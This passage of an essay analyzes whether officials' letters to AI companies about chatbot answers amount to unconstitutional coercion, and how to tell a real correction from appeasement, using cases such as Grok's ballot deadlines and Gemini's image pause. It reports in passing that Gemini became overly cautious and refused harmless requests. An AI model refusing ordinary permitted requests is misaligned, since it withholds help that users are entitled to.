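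The justices also protected an official's freedom to criticize a belief "forcefully in the hopes of persuading others to follow her lead," as Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a passage quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024). But the official may not use the power of her office to punish people who hold that belief.

The case was at an early stage, so the Court assumed that the NRA's allegations were true without deciding whether they were. In 2025, despite the Supreme Court's unanimous ruling for the NRA, an appeals court dismissed the suit again, reasoning that the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable.

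### A senator writes to Amazon

Neither Vullo nor the Rhode Island commission was a legislator. The case most similar to a senator's letter about a chatbot is *Kennedy, Jr. v. Warren* (2023), which concerned a bookseller's algorithms. Judge Paul Watford wrote the opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Mark Bennett wrote separately, agreeing with the result but finding the case a closer call.

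In September 2021 Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Amazon's chief executive about books that spread false information on COVID-19. She named *The Truth About COVID-19*, which Amazon had labeled a best seller, and asked the company to review its algorithms immediately. She gave it 14 days to publish a report on the extent to which its algorithms directed customers to such books and a plan to stop this. She published the letter the next day. The book's authors and publisher, together with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had written the foreword, sued Warren. They asked a court to order her to remove the letter from her website, retract it and send no more like it.

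The Ninth Circuit used four factors to separate persuasion from coercion.

Watford first considered Warren's word choice and tone. Warren had accused Amazon of "peddling misinformation" and called its conduct "potentially unlawful." Watford thought "potentially unlawful" probably referred to an earlier complaint about unauthorized face masks. Even if it covered the book, he wrote, an official may give a legal opinion without threatening anybody. Warren had made a request, and she didn't pester Amazon when it kept selling the book.

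The next factor was Warren's authority over Amazon. As a single senator, she could not penalize the company, and Watford thought it would have been unreasonable for Amazon to believe otherwise. The plaintiffs pointed to her long record of pursuing Amazon over antitrust, but he didn't see how this made punishment over a book any more likely.

The court then asked whether the recipient had felt threatened. There was no evidence that Amazon had changed its algorithms. Amazon refused to advertise the book some weeks later, but nothing showed that it had advertised the book before. Barnes & Noble had removed the book from its website the day after Warren published the letter, but Watford doubted that a company would feel coerced by a complaint about its competitor. He thought it more likely that Warren's argument had persuaded the bookseller or that it feared a public backlash. An official may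 lawfully cause either.

The last factor, which Watford called perhaps the most important, was whether Warren had mentioned any consequences for refusing, and she hadn't. The plaintiffs suggested that Amazon might have feared prosecution as an accomplice to homicide because Warren had blamed misinformation for deaths. The trial judge had written that this reading "requires a vivid imagination," and the appeals court agreed.

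All four factors favored Warren, and the court held that the plaintiffs had not even raised a serious question about coercion. Bennett thought they had. He pointed out that a senator can refer a company to the Justice Department, push for hearings and subpoenas, or introduce a bill to retaliate. When Warren wrote, her party controlled the Senate and she sat on a subcommittee with jurisdiction over online commerce, so a reasonable reader might have taken her demand for an "immediate" and "public" response as a threat. Bennett still voted against the plaintiffs because a preliminary injunction requires more than showing that this reading is plausible.

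The Ninth Circuit took its four factors from an earlier ruling in Vullo's case, which the Supreme Court threw out in 2024. The factors probably still apply, because the justices noted that other appeals courts used similar ones and objected that the lower court had considered each allegation in isolation.

In terms of the compliance inequality, Watford allowed an official to raise B, the bad publicity a company would suffer, but not to raise L by threatening the company with government action. Companies can't fully separate the two, because public criticism can also be a sign of a future law, as investors' reactions to legislators' tweets suggested.

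### Can a lone legislator coerce?

Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) that the Supreme Court's ruling against Vullo undermines the Ninth Circuit's treatment of Warren. Lakier reads the ruling as a flat ban on "constitutional evasion," meaning the deliberate use of informal power to escape the limits on formal power. On that reading, the attempt itself is the violation, regardless of how large the threat was or whether it worked, and the official's job title doesn't settle the question.

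Lower courts have given two reasons for dismissing suits against members of Congress, and Lakier rejects both. One court held that the publicly expressed views of individual members, however influential, are not actions of the federal government. Lakier answers that the government action in these cases is the attempt to use state power against speech, which a legislator can make. The second reason, given by Watford, is that a single member has no power to punish. Lakier replies that power is a matter of degree, and that courts should look at what a particular legislator can actually do.

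Some legislators have a lot of power. A committee chair can schedule a hearing or a vote that a company dreads. Members with influence over spending can threaten a budget, and Lakier cites Senator Bob Dole's threats to limit federal funding for National Public Radio. Members of the majority can threaten to vote for an expensive regulation. She accepts that many such threats are too implausible to be more than political theater.

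Lakier's argument has a weakness, which she partly concedes: Vullo could investigate and charge the insurers herself. The justices relied heavily on that authority and didn't discuss legislators. Lakier is more persuasive when she says that an official's title alone can't decide a case, because the Court described an official's power as relevant but "not dispositive." But Watford had written almost the same thing. A court could drop the sentence about what a single member of Congress can do and still find no threat in Warren's letter. Lakier's argument would make more difference in a case about a committee chair.

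Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows jawboning suits closely, concluded in *Another Jawboning Case Fails in the Ninth Circuit* that most of them are unwinnable. He was writing about the Warren case, a year before the Supreme Court ruled on Vullo. In his view, most public statements by legislators could never qualify as coercion under the four factors, even if they openly threatened to introduce a punitive bill. He didn't much like the result. He thought Warren had plainly signaled that she would make trouble for Amazon, and he called her letter a political stunt. He thought state legislators were different, since one determined member can sometimes push a bill through alone.

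It makes sense to leave legislators this freedom because threatening to legislate is a large part of their job, and companies benefit from a warning. In 1994 Senators Lieberman and Kohl told video-game makers to create acceptable ratings or face a federal commission. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games are protected speech, so under Lakier's rule a court might have had to ask whether Congress could have imposed those ratings itself. If it couldn't, the senators were using a bill to get what the Constitution denied them, rather than offering the industry a choice between two lawful outcomes. Nobody could have answered that question with confidence in 1994, and making senators liable for guessing wrong would silence a lot of ordinary political speech.

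Courts have also defended officials' freedom to criticize. Volokh (2025), a First Amendment scholar who was one of the NRA's lawyers, described several such cases to the Senate Commerce Committee. In one, a congressman and a state legislator accused a security firm of conspiracies, asked agencies to investigate it and urged them not to hire it. The firm lost contracts, but an appeals court ruled in 1999 that it had no right to stop the legislators from speaking. Volokh thinks an official may even ask a newspaper to hold a story that would endanger a source. He is more cautious about powerful executive officials, because a company that depends on its regulator may take a polite request as an order.

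Lakier agrees that officials may denounce companies as harshly as they like, but she would not let them offer to withhold criticism in exchange for compliance. Her example is Thomas Dart, an Illinois sheriff who wanted Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a website that carried sex advertisements. His staff told the companies that the tone of his press conference would change considerably if they cut ties with the site. An appeals court ruled against Dart in 2015, mainly because he had implied that the companies might face prosecution. Lakier would have treated the offer about the press conference as coercion too, since the public learns nothing from criticism that an official agrees not to make. On her view, a senator who publishes an angry letter about a chatbot has a stronger legal position than one who privately offers to withhold the letter if the company complies.

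### Legislative immunity

Members of Congress have a defense that Vullo and Dart lacked. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone from questioning them "in any other place" about what they say in either chamber. Courts also apply the clause to votes, committee hearings and authorized subpoenas. This defense usually ends a lawsuit at the start, so the member doesn't have to explain a motive to a judge. Blackburn was almost certainly immune when she told a Google executive at a Senate hearing to shut Gemma down.

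The immunity covers only legitimate legislative activity, and Lakier notes that it gives members no general power to inquire into private affairs. It also doesn't cover newsletters or press releases. In 1979 the Supreme Court let a scientist sue Senator William Proxmire for mocking his federally funded research on monkeys in both, although Proxmire could have read the same words aloud in the Senate without risk of liability.

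A letter to a company falls somewhere in between. Questions that help a committee write a bill look like legislative work, while a demand to retrain a model looks much less like it. A threat to hold a hearing is even harder to classify, because the hearing itself would be immune. In *United States v. Helstoski* (1979), a bribery case, the Supreme Court held that a promise to perform a legislative act in the future is not itself a legislative act. By that reasoning, a committee chair could lack immunity for threatening a hearing, even though she would be immune for holding it. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to resolve these questions in Warren's case because it found no coercion.

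### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The rule against coercion protects only speech that the government couldn't ban, so it covers a model's answers only if they are speech. If they aren't, a legislator who threatens to pass a law unless the answers change is merely threatening to regulate a product, as Congress regulates cars.

The best-known ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. The company behind Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the public has a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbots write. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as speech at that stage because she wasn't satisfied that the company had explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she allowed the company to raise its users' First Amendment rights,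 which left the argument open for later. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling, and it doesn't bind other judges.

Other courts have treated AI text and images more like ordinary speech. Two days before Conway's decision, a Georgia judge rejected a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The judge applied the usual rules for defamation, including the First Amendment's extra protection for statements about public figures. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-made election content, after a satirist challenged it. That ruling protects a person who uses AI to make something and then chooses to publish it, but it has little bearing on an answer that no human has read before the user sees it.

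The companies' best argument is that they make the choices that shape those answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media platform expresses itself when it decides which posts to show under its own rules. A developer that writes a behavior policy and trains a model to follow it does something similar, arguably with more control. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in that case whether a person still makes an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI system. Nobody at Google, for example, decided to accuse Blackburn of anything. If a company blames such an answer on the limits of the technology, it can't easily claim the answer as its own expression.

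Users have a separate interest, because people can have a right to receive information whatever its source. A senator who quietly shapes a chatbot's answers about abortion or tariffs harms that interest. The users' interest seems a sounder basis for protection than the company's intentions, which are hard to identify in any single sentence the chatbot produces.

Courts will probably distinguish between types of answer. Answers about political controversies have the strongest claim to protection, so pressure over how chatbots rank presidents, as in Missouri's 2025 demand letters, raises the constitutional problem most directly. An answer that coaches a teenager toward suicide has a much weaker claim. A false accusation of rape can be defamatory whether a person or a model writes it, and the First Amendment gives defamation little protection. Blackburn could therefore ask Google to stop Gemma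 from making that accusation without coming close to unconstitutional coercion. Her demand that Google shut down the whole model was broader because it also covered Gemma's lawful output, which was most of what it wrote.

Legislators also ask AI companies to add answers or make existing ones more favorable. Lakier argues that the rule should cover this too, because the First Amendment protects a right not to speak, though she knows of no court that has decided the point. The distinction between adding speech and suppressing it hardly matters with a chatbot, because a user usually gets one answer to a question, and a legislator who obtains a more favorable answer has also suppressed the one it replaced.

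### Three invented letters

Suppose three members of Congress write to the same AI company. The first is a backbencher in the minority party with no seat on a relevant committee. He publishes a letter that accuses the company's chatbot of bias in favor of gun control and asks the company to retrain the model within two weeks.

The second legislator chairs the committee that oversees the industry. She writes privately that her committee will vote on Thursday on a specific bill to bar the company from federal contracts, but that she will take the bill off the agenda if the chatbot stops telling users that tariffs raise prices.

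The third is a senator who has learned that the company's image generator produces sexual images of children. She tells the company to stop, cites the criminal law, and says she will refer the matter to the Justice Department if it does not.

| | Backbencher | Committee chair | Illegal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Angry request | Offer with a condition attached | Demand citing criminal law |
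| Authority | Almost none | Controls the committee's agenda | Can refer the case, but prosecutors decide |
| Company's reaction | Refuses politely | Discusses how to avoid the vote | Starts a repair and calls its lawyers |
| Stated consequence | None | Loss of federal contracts | Possible prosecution |
| Could Congress ban the output? | No | No | Yes |
| Likely result | Lawful | Probably unlawful | Lawful |

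The backbencher is in a safer position than Warren was, because he has less power than she had and, like her, named no penalty. Officials may argue against protected speech, so he can object to answers that Congress couldn't ban.

The chair offered to withhold government action in return for silence on one subject, which is roughly what the NRA accused Vullo of doing. Under Lakier's reading, this is a clear violation. A court that followed Watford closely might hesitate, because the committee's vote alone wouldn't make the bill law and the full chamber might reject it. The stated condition should still be enough, because it ties the bill to a viewpoint and leaves the company little doubt about what she wants.

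A small change would make her letter much harder to challenge. Instead of making an offer, she could announce publicly that the committee will vote on the bill because chatbots mislead the public about the economy, and invite the company to testify. Legislators with good lawyers will take this approach. The company's executives might still draw the same conclusion and change the same answers.

The letter about illegal images contains the most explicit threat of the three, and three of the four factors point toward coercion. It is still lawful, because the factors help identify a threat but don't show whether the speech it targets is protected. In *Bantam Books*, the Supreme Court said that law enforcement officers may consult distributors privately to help them comply with valid laws. A senator isn't a law enforcement officer, but she is asking only for what a prosecutor could demand. Her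 legal position would be weaker if she insisted that the company withdraw the image generator altogether, since that would also suppress lawful pictures, much as Rhode Island's notices kept books from adults.

### Why so few companies sue

The company that received the chair's letter would have a reasonable case, but it probably wouldn't sue, because it would have to accuse the person who controls its legislation and would lose almost nothing by removing a sentence about tariffs. In Lakier's account, the companies that officials press rarely go to court. Backpage sued the sheriff, while the card companies cut it off and stayed out of the case. The NRA sued Vullo, and the insurers settled with her department. In *Bantam Books*, four publishers sued instead of the distributor, Silverstein. The justices explained that a distributor that loses a few titles has too little at stake to sue, while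 a publisher has invested in the book.

A chatbot's answers have no publisher of that kind. The company both distributes them and is the nearest thing they have to an author, so if it gives in, its users are the ones who lose something. To sue, they would need standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy.

The Supreme Court made standing harder to prove in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and several social media users had sued Biden administration officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was coercive. Howe reported in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that Justice Barrett found no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions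 on the plaintiffs' posts. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such material, and some had begun before the officials became involved. Alito (2024) argued in *Murthy Dissent* that the officials had coerced the platforms and that the Court should have said so.

A user therefore has to prove that pressure caused a particular restriction. Other possible causes make this difficult, just as they make it hard to credit senators with the changes at Meta or Character.AI. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* could at least point to posts that had disappeared, but a chatbot user would have to show that an answer would have been different without the letter. Answers vary between attempts, and companies keep their training data private. The Court also rejected a broad claim by people who had only wanted to read the posts, requiring a specific connection to a speaker. It isn't obvious who the speaker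 would be when a chatbot produces the speech. A software developer whose product depended on a withdrawn model might have a better claim, since it could show a financial loss.

The company wouldn't face the same difficulty. As Lakier points out, an official's direct target can complain about the threat itself, whether or not it worked. But the company would gain little by winning. Will Creeley, legal director of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told senators in *Testimony of Will Creeley* (2025) that people can't sue federal officials for damages over First Amendment violations, which removes the main deterrent. He was testifying at the same hearing where Blackburn complained about Gemma. Without damages, a plaintiff can ask only for an order against future pressure and must show that more is likely, which is hard to do when a chair got what she wanted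 from one letter and has no reason to send another.

Creeley also complained that the people affected usually can't see the pressure, and that neither the government nor the companies want to reveal it. He and Lakier favor laws requiring officials to disclose such contacts. Creeley's model bill covers only federal agencies and social media companies, so it would not require disclosure of a committee chair's private letter about a chatbot.

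## Correcting an error or pleasing a politician

A court's finding that a legislator did not coerce a company doesn't show whether the company's model improved. A company can respond to a lawful letter by replacing a true answer with a flattering one, or to an unlawful threat by fixing a real fault. Judging the change itself requires determining whether it corrected an error or only pleased a politician.

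A correction brings a model closer to a standard that would apply even if nobody powerful had complained, such as a public record, a criminal law or the company's own rules. A change is appeasement if the company makes it because it pleases an official, and the company's own standards, applied evenly, would not support it. Outsiders rarely learn a company's motive, and motives are often mixed. If a company fixes a real error mainly because a senator is angry, that is still a correction, because its standards would support the same change for anyone.

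### Four tests

Outsiders can at least partly answer four questions about a change:

1. Was the output wrong or harmful by a standard independent of the person complaining?
2. Would the company make the same change for the other party?
3. Does the change also protect people without power?
4. Can the company defend the change from its published behavior policy?

An independent standard is easy to find for a date or a criminal record but much harder for a moral judgment. Politicians can be right about themselves, and Gemma's accusation against Senator Blackburn was false regardless of who pointed it out.

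A tester can check whether a change is even-handed by asking the model the same question about a Democrat and a Republican in similar positions. The answers can differ as long as the model applies the same standard to both. If only one of two senators has a fraud conviction, a fair answer will include it, and that senator will look worse.

The third question separates a general repair from a narrow patch, but a narrow patch isn't necessarily appeasement. Blocking one senator's name to stop a false accusation corrects an error, though only for that senator.

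For the fourth, the policy has to be older than the complaint, since a company could otherwise write a rule to fit a change it had just made. The policy also has to be specific enough that an outsider could have used it to predict the change. A promise to be fair and helpful is too vague, because almost any change is consistent with it.

Four cases had quite different results. Three date from 2024 and concern products the companies have long since replaced, but these cases are unusually well documented.

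### Grok and the ballot deadlines

President Biden withdrew from the election on July 21, 2024. Within hours, Grok was wrongly telling users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas, which implied that Kamala Harris could not appear on the ballot there. The parties still had time to change their candidates in all nine states. Only paying subscribers could use Grok, but people shared its answer in posts that reached millions.

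On August 5, five secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states and are not legislators, wrote to Elon Musk. Their letter, which the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) published, says Grok had stopped repeating the error on July 31, before they wrote. The secretaries also asked X to send anyone with an election question to CanIVote.org, a nonpartisan site that their national association runs. ChatGPT already did this under an arrangement between OpenAI and the association.

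Fernando (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* that by August 26, Grok was displaying a link to Vote.gov, another official site, above its answers about the election. The secretaries thanked X for the link. X didn't comment, but the letter probably prompted the change, since the link was close to the secretaries' distinctive request.

A legislator was also involved, though less directly. On August 12 Jerrold Nadler, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, asked its Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, to investigate X. The letter (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2024) quotes Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, describing X's response as "the equivalent of a shoulder shrug." Simon's remark appeared in a newspaper the day before the secretaries' letter, so someone had evidently raised the problem with X earlier. A private complaint may have led to the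 July 31 correction.

The change easily passes the first three tests. State law sets ballot deadlines, and Grok gave the wrong ones. The link appeared whichever candidate a user supported, and the secretaries came from both parties, according to CNN's *Election officials urge Elon Musk to stop his AI chatbot*. The change mainly helped voters who might otherwise have believed Grok's answer.

X did less well on the fourth test because it gave no reason. The secretaries supplied one by quoting Musk's 2022 post that the platform should become the most accurate source of information in the world, but that is an ambition more than a behavior policy. The link was also a modest fix. It didn't train Grok on election law, and Fernando noted that it didn't seem to address the misleading images of candidates people were making with Grok.

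### Google's images of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Vikings, a female pope and American founders of various races when users asked for historical figures. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people on February 22, three weeks after launching the feature. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) describes the public criticism before the pause, some of it from Musk.

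The letters from officials came after the pause, so they could not have caused it. On February 28, Senator Josh Hawley (2024) called on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to testify under oath. Montana's attorney general, who is not a legislator, wrote to Google the same day. Three Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and JD Vance, wrote on June 3.

The senators could in principle have affected what Google did, but the repair they asked for was already under way when they wrote in June. Google had promised extensive testing the day after the pause, and Pichai had told employees in February that the work would continue "for however long it takes" (Allyn, 2024). The June letter, from Senator Cynthia Lummis and the others, asked how Google would change its training and whether it would commit to putting factual accuracy above ideology. Google began restoring images of people in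 late August, at first for paying customers using English. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, it had a new image model, better evaluation sets and "red-teaming exercises," in which testers deliberately try to make a product fail.

Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engineers had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't always produce players of one ethnicity, but they hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than they intended and was refusing harmless requests.

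The images were wrong by two independent standards, the historical record and what the user had asked for. The second is unusually easy to test here, because the tester only has to change one word of the request. According to the Montana Department of Justice (2024), Gemini refused to draw white families but drew families of other races. Raghavan wrote that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" and one for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should both get an accurate result. Requiring images to match the request protects any user, powerful or not. During the pause, however, everyone also lost the accurate pictures.

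Google's published policy gave it only a partial defense. The company had general AI principles before the launch, but Raghavan specified what a request for images of people should produce only after the pause.

Only some of the senators' complaints were about facts. In Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), the senators object that Gemini wouldn't answer whether Hamas was a designated terrorist group, which anyone can look up. They also object that it wouldn't say whether Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society. Nearly everybody would find the second refusal absurd, but no official list settles the comparison. A company that trains a model to stop evading such comparisons has to decide which ones the model should answer, and it can't do that by looking up facts.

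### Meta AI and the attempt on Trump's life

After a gunman shot Donald Trump at a campaign rally in July 2024, Meta's chatbot refused to discuss the attack and sometimes denied that it had happened. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Kaplan (2024), Meta's vice president for global policy, explained that the company had programmed the chatbot to give a generic non-answer because the model's training data predated the shooting and false accounts were circulating. Kaplan wrote that Meta had since updated the responses and "should have done this sooner." The denials were unintended, and Meta was still working on them.

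On August 14, about two weeks later, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meta to ask for all its internal policies on how it designed and managed the chatbot. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Seeks Information from Google and Meta on Potential Censorship* (2024) quotes the chatbot's claim that there "was no real assassination attempt on Donald Trump." Comer could issue subpoenas, so his letter was more serious than most, but it came too late to have caused the update.

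The denials were false, and they wronged people other than Trump, since the gunman killed a man in the crowd. The refusals are harder to judge. Refusing to answer for a few hours while the facts are unclear is a reasonable precaution, but it becomes less reasonable every day after that.

We don't know whether Meta would have done the same for a Democrat. Kaplan presented the block as a way of handling breaking news, which suggests a general rule, but the update he announced concerned one shooting. If Meta had promised to review every such block after, say, 48 hours, any attack's victims would have benefited and outsiders could have checked whether Meta kept its promise. Kaplan didn't cite a published rule on when the chatbot should refuse.

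Comer sent a similar letter to Google, whose autocomplete suggested searches about the assassination attempts on Harry Truman and Gerald Ford but not the one on Trump. The fact-checking site PolitiFact checked several such claims. Google acknowledged that autocomplete wasn't making predictions about the shooting. But when the fact-checkers tried to recreate a search from a widely shared video by typing "President Donald," the first suggestion was Donald Trump, followed by Donald Duck. If a company changes its product before reproducing a complaint, it may be correcting an error that doesn't exist.

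### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

On July 9, 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. An advocacy group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Trump last. Bailey called this censorship of the president.

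Bailey wasn't a legislator either, and unlike a senator he could sue. In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) asked for "voluntary compliance" but cited Missouri's consumer-protection law. He also suggested that the company could lose a federal immunity that protects neutral publishers if its answers were biased. He demanded all documents on why its chatbot, Copilot, had ranked Trump unfavorably.

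Bailey may have demanded that Microsoft explain an answer Copilot never gave. He told Microsoft that Copilot was one of three chatbots that had put Trump last and that another had refused to answer, but his press release lists the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. If only three chatbots put Trump last, one of these accounts must be wrong.

Bailey thought any ranking with Trump at the bottom contradicted objective facts. He pointed out that Trump had moved the American embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and has Jewish relatives. When JTA put the question to ChatGPT for its article *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, the chatbot cited other facts: Trump had dined with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, used the slur "shylock" and accused Jews who vote for Democrats of disloyalty.

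Both lists can be accurate. The ranking depends on how much weight policy toward Israel gets compared with personal conduct. Suppose, with invented scores, that Trump gets 9 out of 10 for policy and 2 for conduct, while another president gets 6 for both. If *w* is the weight on policy, Trump ranks higher when

9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) > 6

which is true when *w* is more than about 0.57. Someone who gives policy 60% of the weight will put Trump first, and someone who gives it 50% will put him second. Neither has made a factual error, so the complaint about the ranking fails the first test. Bailey also complained about chatbots' answers on the dates of the nation's founding, and a wrong date would certainly be an error, but he gave Microsoft no example of one.

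A company could still respond well to a bad complaint. Moving Trump up the list because Missouri's attorney general objected would count as appeasement under all four tests. It would be better to have the chatbot explain that the question can refer to policy or to conduct, give the evidence on each, and do this for every president. That would be even-handed, and a company whose policy already called for balanced answers on disputed questions could easily defend it. Refusing to rank politicians at all would also be even-handed, but less useful.

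No lawsuit followed the threat, and it isn't clear that any of the companies changed anything. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or didn't reply to questions from Platformer, the newsletter that published *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. The free-speech group FIRE argues in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that the threat "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its outputs, but it offers no example of a revised answer.

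Bailey himself did badly on a version of the second test. As Kazaryan and Haek pointed out, his name is at the top of Missouri's 2023 complaint about Biden-era jawboning, in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. Platformer also noted that he hadn't written to Musk's xAI, although Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" at about the same time. Antisemitic chatbots may therefore not have been his main concern.

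A government that runs its own chatbot can change the chatbot's answers without writing a letter. The Trump administration launched one on America.gov on September 29, 2026, and at first it contradicted the president's claim that he won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users still got answers while others got refusals. Nobody has shown that an official ordered the change, and the chatbot continued to reject other Trump claims. But the original answer was correct, so replacing it with a refusal fails the first test, regardless of who made the decision.

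In this table, the two Missouri rows are changes a company could have made, not ones that any company is known to have made.

| Change | Was the output wrong or harmful? | Same for the other party? | Protects people without power? | Defensible from published policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok corrects the deadlines and adds a link | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Google pauses and rebuilds images of people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
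| Meta AI starts answering about the shooting | Denials yes, refusals debatable | Unknown | Somewhat | No rule cited |
| A chatbot moves Trump up the ranking | No | No | No | No |
| A chatbot explains the criteria for every president | Debatable | Yes | Somewhat | Probably |

### How small favors could add up

A company can undo one bad change. The larger worry is that many small ones will gradually make models kinder to the powerful without anyone having planned it. The argument has four premises:

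1. Companies respond to officials.
2. Officials complain most about answers on themselves and their allies.
3. Fixes follow complaints.
4. Repeated fixes shift the training target, the behavior that post-training rewards.

The case for the first premise is mostly about incentives. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Platformer that the formal rule against coercion "doesn't matter if the political incentives are to try to appease." Platformer also lists decisions by social media companies that followed Republican complaints, such as Meta's decision to stop fact-checking political speech. But companies often respond to officials without giving them anything. OpenAI went ahead with its advertisements after Senator Markey's letter, and X apparently dismissed the ballot complaint at first. The premise is probably true of changes that a company loses little by making, which unfortunately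 include most changes to a single answer about a politician.

The second premise is false as stated, or at least nobody has counted enough letters to support it. Many of the letters to AI companies have been about children, security or fraud. Keith reported that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Google about schools, and ABC News reported that senators asked about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Fifteen states demanded answers about the same attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published a letter on chatbots and children that expressly deferred discussion of Meta's rules on false statements.

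Elected officials can also speak for people a company has little reason to listen to. A voter who believes a false deadline may never learn that it was wrong, and so may never complain. The five secretaries of state represented 37 million people between them, and noticing such errors was part of their job.

The premise is more accurate if it covers only complaints about political answers. Comer and Bailey wrote about Trump, Nadler wrote about Harris, and Blackburn wrote about herself. This is natural, since politicians and their staff look themselves up. Even so, three of the four complaints concerned real falsehoods.

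Even a complaint about ideology may have merit. Schaul (2026) tested leading models in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* and found that most leaned left. If a model starts out leaning left, a change that pleases Republicans may bring it closer to neutral, and it isn't appeasement just because Republicans are in power.

The third premise has a timing problem. In all three 2024 cases, the company began to fix the fault before the first known public letter from an official. Google acted six days before Hawley's statement, X five days before the secretaries' letter, and Meta about two weeks before Comer's. The officials and the companies were probably reacting to the same public outcry, and some of the officials reacted late.

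This doesn't rule out private calls, and there is some evidence on the other side. X added its link after the secretaries asked for one. Google kept Gemma on AI Studio through Robby Starbuck's lawsuit but removed it within hours of Blackburn's letter becoming public. That compares only two complaints, one a lawsuit and the other a letter. Better evidence would compare how many days a company takes to fix the same kind of error for an official and for an ordinary user. Companies could calculate this from their own records, but none seems to have published the result.

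The fourth premise matters most, because without it the changes stay small. Many fixes never reach training, so a company can grant many requests without changing the underlying model. For example, Grok's link to Vote.gov was a line of text above the answer, and Meta could switch its block on and off.

But a complaint could plausibly change what a model is trained to do. Companies often turn an embarrassing answer into a test question for the next model before its release. Engineers may then write examples of better answers, or tell the people who compare answers which kind to prefer. After enough complaints from politicians, criticism of officials would tend to score badly in the training data. The data wouldn't show that this pattern began with letters, and the model might learn to soften its criticism of officials who never wrote one.

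Raghavan's account of Gemini shows that the effects of training can spread in this way. Google wanted Gemini to show a variety of people in pictures of football players and to be somewhat cautious, but the model also varied the people in pictures of popes and refused harmless requests. No politician had asked for the variety or the caution, so this is evidence that a small adjustment can have wide effects, but not that political pressure has caused such effects.

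### Whether rival parties cancel out

One reply to the fourth premise is that the parties press companies for opposite changes. In August 2024, Nadler accused X of favoring Trump, and two days later Comer accused Google and Meta of hiding information that might help Trump. If a company gave in to both parties, the changes might roughly cancel out.

Whether a change corrects an error or pleases a politician depends on what legislators ask for. Suppose a model gives 100 accurate but unflattering answers about each party's politicians. Each year, each party complains about 20 of the answers, and the company softens 8 for the party in power and 2 for the opposition. Control changes hands after the first year.

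| | Unflattering answers about party A | Unflattering answers about party B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After a year with A in power | 92 | 98 |
| After a year with B in power | 90 | 90 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how pressure from rival parties can keep a model balanced while still making it less candid. After one year, the model favors the party in power. After two years, it treats the parties equally, and a test of left-right bias would find nothing wrong, but users have lost 20 accurate answers about politicians.

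The rivals also have unequal power, because the party that holds the White House can act through federal agencies as well as send letters, and the opposition can't do anything comparable. In July 2026, for example, the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

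Like officials, the owners of AI companies can influence the training target, and they can change a chatbot's politics directly, in an afternoon. Vance, who signed the senators' letter about Gemini and is now vice president, has warned that the people who build AI will push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, complains that Vance seems to make an exception for Musk, the one builder "who's been caught doing it." When the owner's views are the problem, a letter from a hostile senator may be one of the few sources of pressure against them.

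## Measuring whether models favor people in power

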